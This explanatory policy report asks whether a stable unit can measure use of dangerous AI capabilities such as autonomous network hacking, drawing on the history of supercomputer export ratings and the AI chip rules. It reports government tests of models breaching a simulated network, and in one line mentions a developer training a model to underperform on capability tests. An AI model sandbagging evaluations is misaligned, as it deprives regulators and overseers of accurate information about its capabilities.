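# Can a stable unit for measuring use of dangerous AI capabilities be defined?

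## What would a unit of dangerous-capability use have to do?

Some AI models can now do things that governments want to restrict, and breaking into well-defended computer networks is the clearest case so far. One way to restrict such a capability is to limit how much any person or organisation may use it. Suppose a regulator lets a security firm use a model with strong hacking ability to test its clients' defences, up to a yearly limit. The regulator has to state that limit in some quantity, such as hours, dollars, computer operations, words of output or networks breached. That quantity is the unit, and the number of units at which the rule begins to apply is the threshold.

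Models of this kind exist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes the company's Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions first, and a wider group of defenders access later. A few months earlier, OpenAI had restricted its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the US government, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Its rival Anthropic could offer its Mythos 5 model only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

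These rules cover who may use a model, which is a separate question from how much an approved customer may use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that even the question of who may use a model is fairly new, since most safety frameworks and laws cover what developers must do as their models improve and include little about who may obtain the capability afterwards.

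### Use, capability and capacity

Capability use means how much of an AI capability someone draws on over a period. It is easy to confuse with capability, which a model has whether or not anyone runs it, and with hardware capacity, which is the rate at which a set of chips can calculate. If the capability were alcohol, its level would correspond to the strength of the drink, capacity to how fast the tap can pour, and use to the amount of alcohol someone drinks in an evening.

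Use is usually counted in tokens or floating-point operations (FLOP), both of which measure what happens inside the computer. Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, each often part of a word. FLOP are the basic arithmetic steps that the chips carry out to process each token. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a question and answer totaling 750 tokens take about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is roughly a trillion FLOP per token, or two per parameter.

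FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If it sat idle for half the year, it would perform half as many, though its capacity would be the same. So a regulator who knows only what hardware a firm owns can work out the most compute the firm could have used, which may be far more than it did use.

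Training compute is the total FLOP used to make a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a company handling 2.5 billion prompts a day uses around 10²⁷ FLOP on inference in a year, about the level that the largest training runs were approaching. The compute thresholds now in law, such as the one in the EU AI Act, apply to training, and Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that they do not cover inference. They sort models by likely capability but do not measure how much the models are used.

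Ansari also describes how capability can depend on use. A model can often do more if it uses more compute at inference, for example by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. The same model is therefore somewhat more capable for a customer with a large allowance than for one with a small allowance. The distinction between capability and use still holds for most purposes, but it is less clear than the distinction between the strength of a whisky and how much of it someone drinks.

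### When a threshold fails and when a unit fails

A threshold can go out of date while its unit remains sound. A country that lowers its drink-driving limit can still measure alcohol in milligrams. If the law instead allowed drivers two glasses of any drink, it would be strict for people who drink weak beer and very lax for people who drink whisky. Raising or lowering the number of glasses would not fix this, because the amount of alcohol in a glass depends on the drink.

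The same two problems arise with AI, and they are easy to confuse because technical progress causes both. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed for the same result, apart from hardware improvements. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. If every model improved at the same steady pace, a regulator could lower the limit on a schedule, and the unit would be crude but usable.

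The harder case is when very different models are in use at the same time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a test of three OpenAI models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9's news explainer *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

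If the firm's allowance were $10,000 a year, it would pay for about 23 such break-ins with GPT-6 Astra, about 60 with GPT-6.2 Astra and, on this evidence, none with Sol. The absolute numbers are not very reliable, because the institute had turned the models' safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Sol might also have got in with more time or tokens. But all three models faced the same network, and the gap between them is so wide that no single dollar figure would be about right for all three.

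A regulator could respond by setting a different limit for each model. That amounts to using a conversion factor, a number that turns tokens or FLOP on a given model into a common unit, much as the alcohol percentage on a bottle turns a volume of drink into a volume of pure alcohol. This works for drinks because beer and whisky contain the same substance. A large part of the question is whether AI models also supply the same thing in different strengths or do different things.

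### Four requirements

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the features that make training compute attractive to regulators, including that it tracks risk, people can measure and verify it, and it is hard to get around. A unit of use needs a version of each of these features. It also has to let people add amounts of use together, which matters much less for a rule applied to one model at a time.

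**A given number of units should let a user accomplish about the same things, whichever model they use and whatever the year.** The danger may still change, because the harm a break-in tool can do depends partly on the defences it meets. The article notes that even a measure of compute that allowed for algorithmic progress would miss the arrival of better protective measures. It seems too much to ask that a unit keep up with the whole world's defences, and if those improve, the regulator can raise the threshold. How close "about the same" has to be depends on the rule. An error of a factor of two might be tolerable in a yearly quota, but a factor of a hundred would make the quota meaningless.

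**Amounts should add up.** The firm's use in March plus its use in June should give its use for both months, and two firms with half an allowance each should pose about as much danger as one firm with a whole one. In measurement theory, the study of when numbers can properly represent things in the world, this property is called additivity. Mass is additive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a balance, where putting weights together on one pan corresponds to adding their numbers, so two one-kilogram weights balance a two-kilogram weight.

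An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale fixes this by starting from absolute zero, but temperatures still do not add. Two buckets of water at 300 kelvin, poured together, are still at 300 kelvin. The physicist Norman Campbell, in a 1920 passage that appears in *Fundamental Measurement*, held that weight and length are different because people can find "a physical process of addition" for them.

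A regulator cannot add capability scores into a yearly total because capability, like temperature, does not add up across copies of a model. Two copies of a model that passes 60% of a hacking test do not make a model that passes 120% of it. Many test scores may be even less informative than temperatures because they only rank models, just as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10 without giving the step from 5 to 6 a definite size.

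FLOP, tokens and dollars look much better, since anyone can add them, but the danger doesn't necessarily add up along with the count. Campbell's treatment of electrical resistance, which the encyclopedia also describes, shows that whether quantities add can depend on how the parts are joined. Resistances add when the resistors are connected end to end, but when the same resistors are connected side by side, the total is smaller than any one of them.

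AI use may have the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in at Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Ten half-hour runs would take nearly as long in total, but quite possibly none would succeed unless the user could carry work over from one run to the next. Producing a second copy of an attack that someone already has increases the computing cost but adds little danger. A usable unit need not be perfectly additive, but anyone who proposes one should be able to explain which ways of splitting and combining use it can handle.

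**Someone should be able to count it.** This takes access to the relevant records and an agreed way of counting. Compute records are fairly accessible, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and an auditor could convert those bills into a total number of operations. But there is no settled standard for counting even training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final main training run, while the EU AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so two honest developers could report different totals for the same work. Less is known about inference compute, because developers rarely publish figures on it.

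**The count should be hard to reduce without reducing the danger.** Users can evade a limit deliberately, and Ansari's list of threats includes those who spread their queries over many false identities so that no single account looks large. The count can also fall without any bad faith. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer output tokens. If a firm switched from Sol because Astra was the better product, its token count would fall while its power to do harm rose.

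Limits on dangerous use differ here from limits on pollution or energy use, which they otherwise resemble. Bornstein and Bedi propose yearly tradable allowances for inference FLOP to push companies to be more efficient. If a company finds a way to give the same answers with half the FLOP, their scheme has worked. Under a limit on dangerous use, the same discovery would double the amount of dangerous use everyone is allowed. The first and fourth requirements overlap here, but they address different causes. A unit can lose its meaning through progress that would have happened anyway, and it can lose it faster because the rule rewards people for using less of whatever the regulator counts.

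### Who would use such a unit, and what the candidates are

Several kinds of rule would need a unit of use, but some would need a more accurate one than others. A reporting duty, which requires heavy users to tell a regulator what they are doing, probably needs the least accuracy. If the unit is off by a factor of five, some firms file unnecessary reports and some worrying users escape notice for a while. Errors matter more for a quota, or for a licence required above a certain level of use, because they either stop legitimate security work or permit what the rule was supposed to prevent.

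A permit market depends most on additivity. If one firm sells part of its allowance to another, total danger stays the same only if that amount represents the same danger when the buyer uses it on its own model. A treaty between states depends most on counting, because each side would have to trust figures about computers its rival controls, and the two sides would probably be running different models.

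The candidate units range roughly from measures of inputs to measures of outcomes. FLOP measure inputs, since they count the computation chips did, regardless of the result. Tokens are a little closer to outcomes, since they count what the model read and wrote. Quality-adjusted price is closer still, since it is meant to measure what a customer's money bought. Completed tasks, such as networks breached or working exploits written, measure outcomes.

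Moving from counting FLOP towards counting completed tasks should generally bring the measure closer to the danger, but make it harder to carry out and to add up. Completed tasks vary much more than FLOP do. Breaching a small firm's neglected server and breaching a hardened research network would each count as one task, and someone would have to decide how many of the first equal one of the second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a similar trade-off between training compute and tests of what a model can do. The tests correspond more closely to risk, but they cost more, have no standard method and are harder for outsiders to verify, and a developer could train a model to underperform on them. Governments have the most experience measuring inputs, since export-control officials spent decades rating computers by how fast they could calculate.

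## Why did the units for computer export control go out of date?

For decades the United States restricted foreign sales of its fastest computers, because a hostile government could use them to design nuclear weapons, work on encryption or run military operations. From the early 1990s until 2006, officials used composite theoretical performance (CTP) to decide which computers were too powerful to sell freely. Manufacturers calculated this rating from a machine's design and expressed it in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

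CTP measured a computer's capacity, regardless of how its owner used it. Capacity should be easier to measure than use, since a manufacturer can rate a computer once, before it leaves the factory. The system still broke down, because ordinary computers kept outgrowing the limits and CTP gradually stopped ranking computers correctly.

### How the limits rose

The Commerce Department set the threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them instead.

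The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994. The department had wanted 2,000, but Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, would not accept a threshold above 1,500.

In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration stopped defining supercomputers and set different limits for different countries. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) removed the limit for Western Europe, Japan and other close allies, and kept a near-total ban for countries such as Iran and North Korea. In about fifty countries that worried US officials, including China, Russia and India, civilian buyers could buy computers rated up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. Officials hoped these limits would last 18 to 24 months.

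Congress then made the limits harder to change. A defence act of November 1997 required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those fifty countries. A sale needed a licence if any of four departments objected. To raise this threshold, the president had to send Congress a written justification and then wait six months.

The limit for civilian buyers in China, Russia and the rest of that group rose from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS in August 1999, then to 20,000 in early 2000, 28,000 that August, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in March 2002. In December 2003 the *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), from the same bureau under its new name, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced that the general control level had also risen to 190,000. Computers below that level needed no licence, except for export to countries under embargo or sanctions.

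The rise from 2,000 to 190,000 is a factor of 95, or about six and a half doublings. Between the act of November 1997 and the rule of December 2003, that is one doubling every 11 months. But the level for notifying the government had already reached 190,000 by March 2002, under a rule in the Federal Register (2002), which shortens the doubling time to eight months.

The limit rose faster than chips improved. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000. The power of an ordinary machine perhaps tripled while the limit went from 28,000 to 190,000, almost seven times as high. Part of the difference came from computers with more processors, and part came from officials catching up with what buyers could already do. Officials tripled the limit in January 2001, five months after the previous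 increase. One reason they gave, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), was that people could get the same power by clustering, which means linking many personal computers to work on one problem. A regulator who had scheduled the increases by chip speed alone would have fallen well behind what buyers could do.

From July 1999 the bureau promised to review the limits every six months, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) repeated that promise when it put the 28,000 limit into its rules. Even so, officials overlooked a figure of 500 MTOPS in one clause of the licensing rules through successive revisions, while the main limit rose to many times that level. They noticed it in 2006.

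These increases do not by themselves show that MTOPS was a bad unit, since officials could have kept raising the limit if the rating had still ranked computers correctly. Working through the calculation helps explain why it stopped doing so.

### How manufacturers calculated a rating

The bureau's 1994 rule sets out the method's three steps in full. The manufacturer first found R, the number of operations, in millions, that each processing unit could finish per second. For floating-point arithmetic, the kind that most scientific work uses, R was the faster of the addition and multiplication rates. For whole-number arithmetic, it was a third of the addition rate.

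The next step adjusted for word length, the number of bits in each number that the machine handled. The manufacturer multiplied R by

L = 1/3 + (word length)/96

which is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. If a unit could work at several word lengths, the manufacturer took whichever gave the highest result. That result was the unit's theoretical performance, TP.

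The last step combined the units, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

The bureau knew that two processors together do less than twice the work of one, because processors lose time waiting for one another. The coupling factors, C, allowed for this loss and were a serious attempt at additivity. When the processors shared a memory, every C was 0.75. When special data links joined processors with separate memories, C was at most 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that, and slow links reduced it further.

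Suppose a machine has four processors that share a memory. Each runs at 500 million cycles a second and completes one 64-bit floating-point operation per cycle. R is 500 and L is 1, so each processor has a TP of 500. The machine's CTP is 500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500, or 1,625 MTOPS, just enough to make it a supercomputer under the 1994 definition.

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, had agreed on in December 2005. APP is simpler to calculate. The manufacturer takes each processor's peak rate of 64-bit (or longer) additions and multiplications, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations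 per second.

The four processors have a combined peak rate of 2 billion operations per second, or 0.002 trillion. With ordinary processors the machine's APP is 0.3 × 0.002, or 0.0006 WT. With vector processors it is 0.0018 WT. Small changes to the machine bring out the differences between the two measures:

| Version of the machine | CTP (MTOPS) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary processors sharing a memory | 1,625 | 0.0006 |
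| The same, but each can do two 32-bit operations per cycle instead of one 64-bit operation | 2,167 | 0.0006 |
| The same as the first, but with vector processors | 1,625 | 0.0018 |
| Four separate one-processor computers on an office network | 500 each | 0.00015 each |

### Why the ratings stopped ranking computers properly

The government explained why it dropped CTP in the rule that introduced APP (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). One reason was that the CTP formula counted operations on short numbers, which were of little use in weapons design. By then, cheap desktop chips had extra circuits for sound and video that did many of these operations at once, and the bureau estimated that counting them overstated the machines' scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. The second row of the table shows a milder case, in which the rating rises by a third although the machine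 does no more 64-bit work than before.

A more serious complaint was that CTP did not distinguish a special-order vector supercomputer from a collection of cheap processors, as the third row shows. The bureau considered vector machines far more valuable for national security, so the new unit gives them a weight of 0.9 and other machines 0.3. A vector machine therefore counts three times as much as an ordinary one with the same peak rate. The bureau described the 0.3 as a rough approximation, based on how the two types performed over a range of applications. The weights reflect the machines and military programs of about 2005, and there is no particular reason to expect the ratio to stay at three.

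A formula can go out of date because hardware changes or because people find a dangerous use for operations it ignores. For example, a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is. That made sense when officials worried about scientific simulation, but AI systems do most of their arithmetic with shorter numbers. The current US rules for AI chips use a different measure, total processing performance.

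*Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had criticised CTP six years earlier. It objected that the rating depended heavily, if not exclusively, on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. At a meeting in December 1997, officials, academics and computer companies had compared the ratings with the performance of real machines. They found differences of up to a factor of two and expected them to grow.

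An error of a factor of two would not have ruined the system, but clustering was a much worse problem, because both CTP and APP leave out any combination of computers that communicate over an ordinary local network. A thousand of the invented 500-MTOPS processors joined by special links would have a CTP of about 177,000 MTOPS. A thousand ordinary computers with the same processors, on an office network, would count as separate machines of 500 MTOPS each. The networked version would be slower on many problems, because data would take longer to travel, but certainly not 350 times slower on all of them.

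By May 1999, clusters built from parts on general sale had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set for China and Russia in August 2000. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security." GAO also found a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries subject to the limits.

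In a sense, this was a failure of additivity. The formula added processors inside one machine fairly well, but the law applied to each sale separately, so a buyer could stay under the limit on every purchase and combine the purchases afterwards. Buyers could also get round the limit with a single computer. GAO describes a machine with slots for four processors that needs no licence because it is exported with only one slot filled. The owner then buys the other three processors.

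### Why officials could not find a better unit

GAO listed twelve ideas for repairing the controls. One was to count processors. A limit such as eight processors would not have to rise as chips got faster, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and the count was no better a guide to performance than MTOPS. Another idea was to run a standard test program, such as Linpack, on each machine. The industry already used Linpack to compare supercomputers, and a test like this would measure a computer's actual performance rather than its theoretical maximum. However, the result changed with the operating system, and some in the industry expected designers to find ways around any particular test.

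Other proposals kept the performance rating but tied the limit to the performance of current computers. Sandia National Laboratory suggested that the Commerce Department identify every six months which US chips had entered mass production, and set the limit at a multiple of the performance of one such chip. Other experts wanted to require a licence for any machine fast enough to appear on the Top 500, a public list of the world's fastest computers. Either limit would have updated automatically, but an index can track which computers have become common without identifying which are dangerous. A government official told GAO that Sandia's version was flawed because it was not based on national security interests, and the same objection seems to apply to the Top 500 version.

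None of the three measures that the Commerce Department's advisers examined would have dealt with clusters. APP did not either, though the bureau was more open about giving up on controlling them. It set the new limit at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary machines were already on the Top 500 list, and it aimed the control at vector machines and other high-end proprietary systems.

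Changing the unit also changed the limit, by different amounts for different machines. The invented computer rates 1,625 MTOPS or 0.0006 WT with ordinary processors. If its clock ran fast enough for it to reach the new limit of 0.75 WT, it would rate about 2 million MTOPS, more than ten times the old limit of 190,000. With vector processors, it would reach the new limit at about 680,000 MTOPS, less than four times the old one. No single factor could have converted the old limit into the new unit, because the new unit was meant to rank machines differently.

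Officials used a shortcut to convert the minor limits elsewhere in the rules. They found a chip whose CTP equalled the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up, so the new limit depended on which chip they chose. For example, a limit of 6 MTOPS, which roughly matched Intel's 386 processor, became 0.00001 WT.

### Between what officials can control and what armies need

Even with a perfect unit, someone has to decide where to set the limit. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) proposed setting it between two bounds. Some computers are so common, small or easy to assemble that no government can keep them from a determined buyer, and the most powerful of these set the lower bound. A limit below that burdens honest exporters without stopping anyone. The upper bound is the performance required for the military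 work that the government wants to hinder, because a higher limit would leave computers capable of that work uncontrolled.

A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), stated three premises that must hold for any such limit to exist. There must be important security problems that people cannot solve, or can solve only badly, without powerful computers. Some country of concern must have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems. The computers must also have features that make control practical. If any of these premises stops being true, the limit has no purpose, whatever unit it uses.

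The range of workable limits was narrow in 1995. GAO summarised the first study as finding that controls on machines below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become less and less effective, and that many US security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above. The 1996 limits followed these figures closely. At the rate the limits later rose, a limit of 7,000 would reach 10,000 in about half a year.

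The two bounds move for different reasons. The lower bound rises with the market, while the computing that a particular piece of military work requires may hardly change, or may fall as software improves. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. By 2004 any new desktop had at least six times that power. Designing a fighter was still as dangerous to the United States, but officials could no longer control computers of that size, so they could protect only work that needed much larger ones.

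A rising limit could mean that each unit has become less dangerous, for example because defences have improved, or that the government has given up protecting something. The export limits rose mostly for the second reason, and the documents announcing the increases did little to make this clear.

GAO criticized the August 2000 increase in the computer export limit. The president had to show Congress that computers up to the new limit were available abroad, cover all their potential military uses and assess what those uses would mean for national security. The administration based the limit on the market. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001, so the administration set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. GAO counted 22 military uses in the president's report, while the 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 that ran on computers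 up to the new limit. Of those 172, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range newly released to civilian buyers. The president's report did not assess the security impact of any of these uses.

The Defense Department replied that its examples were meant as illustrations, because the military tasks that benefit from computing are "almost ubiquitous." This reply has some merit, since a longer list would not have produced a better limit if nearly every military task gains a little from nearly every computer. But it also undermines the case for having a limit, because it implies that the danger doesn't begin at any particular level of performance.

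The lower bound was not much better defined. In separate testimony, GAO said it could not assess the 1999 increase because the administration had justified it by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable," terms that neither law nor regulation clearly defined. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) had put all computers up to 6,500 MTOPS in that category without giving a test that another official could apply.

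The imprecision of MTOPS also made the upper bound hard to find. The 1998 study warned that MTOPS gave only a rough idea of the computer that a given problem needed. Some machines with higher ratings might be unable to solve it, and some with lower ratings might be able to. The rating at which a military task became possible, which regulators were trying to find, therefore varied from one computer design to the next.

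### What the controls achieved

McLoughlin and Fergusson report that US computer companies wanted the limits raised or abolished. The companies argued that foreign customers could buy from other countries, and that lost sales meant less money for research that the US military now relied on. In 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, argued that neither MTOPS nor any other single number could adequately measure a modern system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought that controls on software worked better than controls on hardware.

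On the other side, Senator Jon Kyl argued that the United States should show self-restraint and not arm countries that threatened it. Some supporters of MTOPS accepted that it was flawed, but they valued having one scale that everyone already used, and they saw no clear replacement. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements.

The trade figures do not settle the dispute, because by 2004 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS and most sales needed no licence. That year the United States sold China $780 million of computers and components, about 3% of US exports of such goods. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to about $35 million in the 2004 financial year. These figures make the burden look light, but they don't measure what a stricter limit would have cost.

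It is even harder to say what the controls prevented. McLoughlin and Fergusson credit CoCom, the Western export-control group of the Cold War, with some effect, because Soviet-bloc technology was found to be in a woeful state when the bloc collapsed. But the Soviet economy had many other problems, and they do not separate the effect of the controls from the effects of those problems.

Two cases from the 1990s are better documented. The United States refused several times to sell Russia computers for nuclear-related work, and Russia then reportedly got 16 IBM machines by evading the licence rules and installed them at the weapons laboratory in Sarov. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre, which opened in the same town in October 1999. In China, US officials discovered that a military research institute in Changsha had a Sun Microsystems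 computer, which a Hong Kong distributor had sold to it without a licence in 1997. The machine was returned to the United States that November. The controls failed to stop either sale, but they gave officials grounds to complain afterwards about machines they could physically locate.

Inspections of delivered computers were patchy. China allowed none until 1998, and in January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 were overdue. Some of the overdue inspections were for computers that no longer needed a licence because the speed threshold had risen.

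The controls did make some things harder. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that building a cluster took relatively little expertise but running one was much harder. Without software from a manufacturer, its operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A country that could not buy a supercomputer therefore needed more labour and time, even if it eventually got comparable power. The length of the delay is unknown. The government never assessed which countries could make good use of which machines, although GAO recommended this in 1998, so it had no baseline for estimating what the controls had denied them.

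The controls probably worked best in their early years, when only a few supercomputers existed and US firms made almost all of them. Officials could then have tracked individual machines using almost any sensible rating. The unit's accuracy became important only once there were too many computers to track, and by then a buyer could assemble a powerful one from parts that no rule covered.

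## What do the AI chip and cloud rules count?

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China. Officials needed a new measure because APP does not count calculations on short numbers, so it could not rate these chips properly. The current measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts those calculations. Like its predecessors, TPP measures capacity rather than use. Since November 2026 the government has also applied it to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which comes closer to limiting use.

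### How to calculate a chip's TPP

An AI chip spends most of its effort multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. TPP starts from the number of these multiply-and-add steps that the chip could do per second at its theoretical peak. The formula, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

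The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use for comparison, can do about 495 trillion steps per second with 16-bit numbers. At two operations per step, that makes 989.5 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 16, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia advertises a speed twice as high for work in which the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero, but the rule doesn't count that increase.

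With 8-bit numbers the H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. A chip can usually handle twice as many numbers if each is half as long, so a plain count of operations would double when a customer switched from 16 bits to 8. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out that doubling. If the result differs between bit lengths, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

CTP also adjusted for bit length, but less fully. Under its formula, a machine's rating would have risen by two-thirds if it did two 8-bit operations in place of each 16-bit one.

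### How chip designers stayed under the limits

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its operations per second (in trillions) times their bit length had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second threshold made sense because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. But it also made the rule easy for designers to avoid. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, versions of its A100 and H100 with the links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. They could do AI calculations as fast as the originals.

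The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers worked around the slower links between chips.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of link speed. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, the bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also came under the main restriction if its performance density was 5.92 or more.

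The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If a manufacturer divided it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit, but all four would still need licences because their density would still be 19.4. Ten equal chips would not need licences, because each would have a TPP of 1,583. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would be more expensive and slower.

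Exporters also had to notify the government before selling some chips just below the main limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. This lower tier started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

The H20 calculated more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, along with any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. The government began granting those licences in August.

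The manufacturers' specifications show how little TPP has to do with the other two speeds:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 896 | 6,000 |
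| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | about 8,000 |

Until January 2026, the US government refused almost all applications to sell powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then began judging applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and named the H200 and the MI325X as examples. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the new policy came with strict conditions and with higher tariffs on chips at the same performance levels.

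The MI325X is within half a percent of the new TPP limit, so officials seem to have fitted the limit to particular products, as they did with the computer limit of August 2000. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, remain above both new limits. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), President Trump said in November 2026 that Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer chips had replaced them.

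### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Freshfields, another law firm, describes how data-centre operators built businesses on renting chips to customers in restricted countries. EconoTimes reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that by the end of 2026 China could have remote access to computing power equal to about a million H100s, with a range from 680,000 to 1.46 million.

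The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Under this rule, anyone who supplies restricted chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the ratings of the chips involved.

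At 15,832 each, that is about 758 H100s. The Institute for Progress's central estimate is some 1,300 times as many.

The rule also applies to a data centre that opens with other customers and passes the threshold later. Centres that were already above it have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or stop the service. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert the chips. Companies with US headquarters don't need this licence if they meet reporting requirements.

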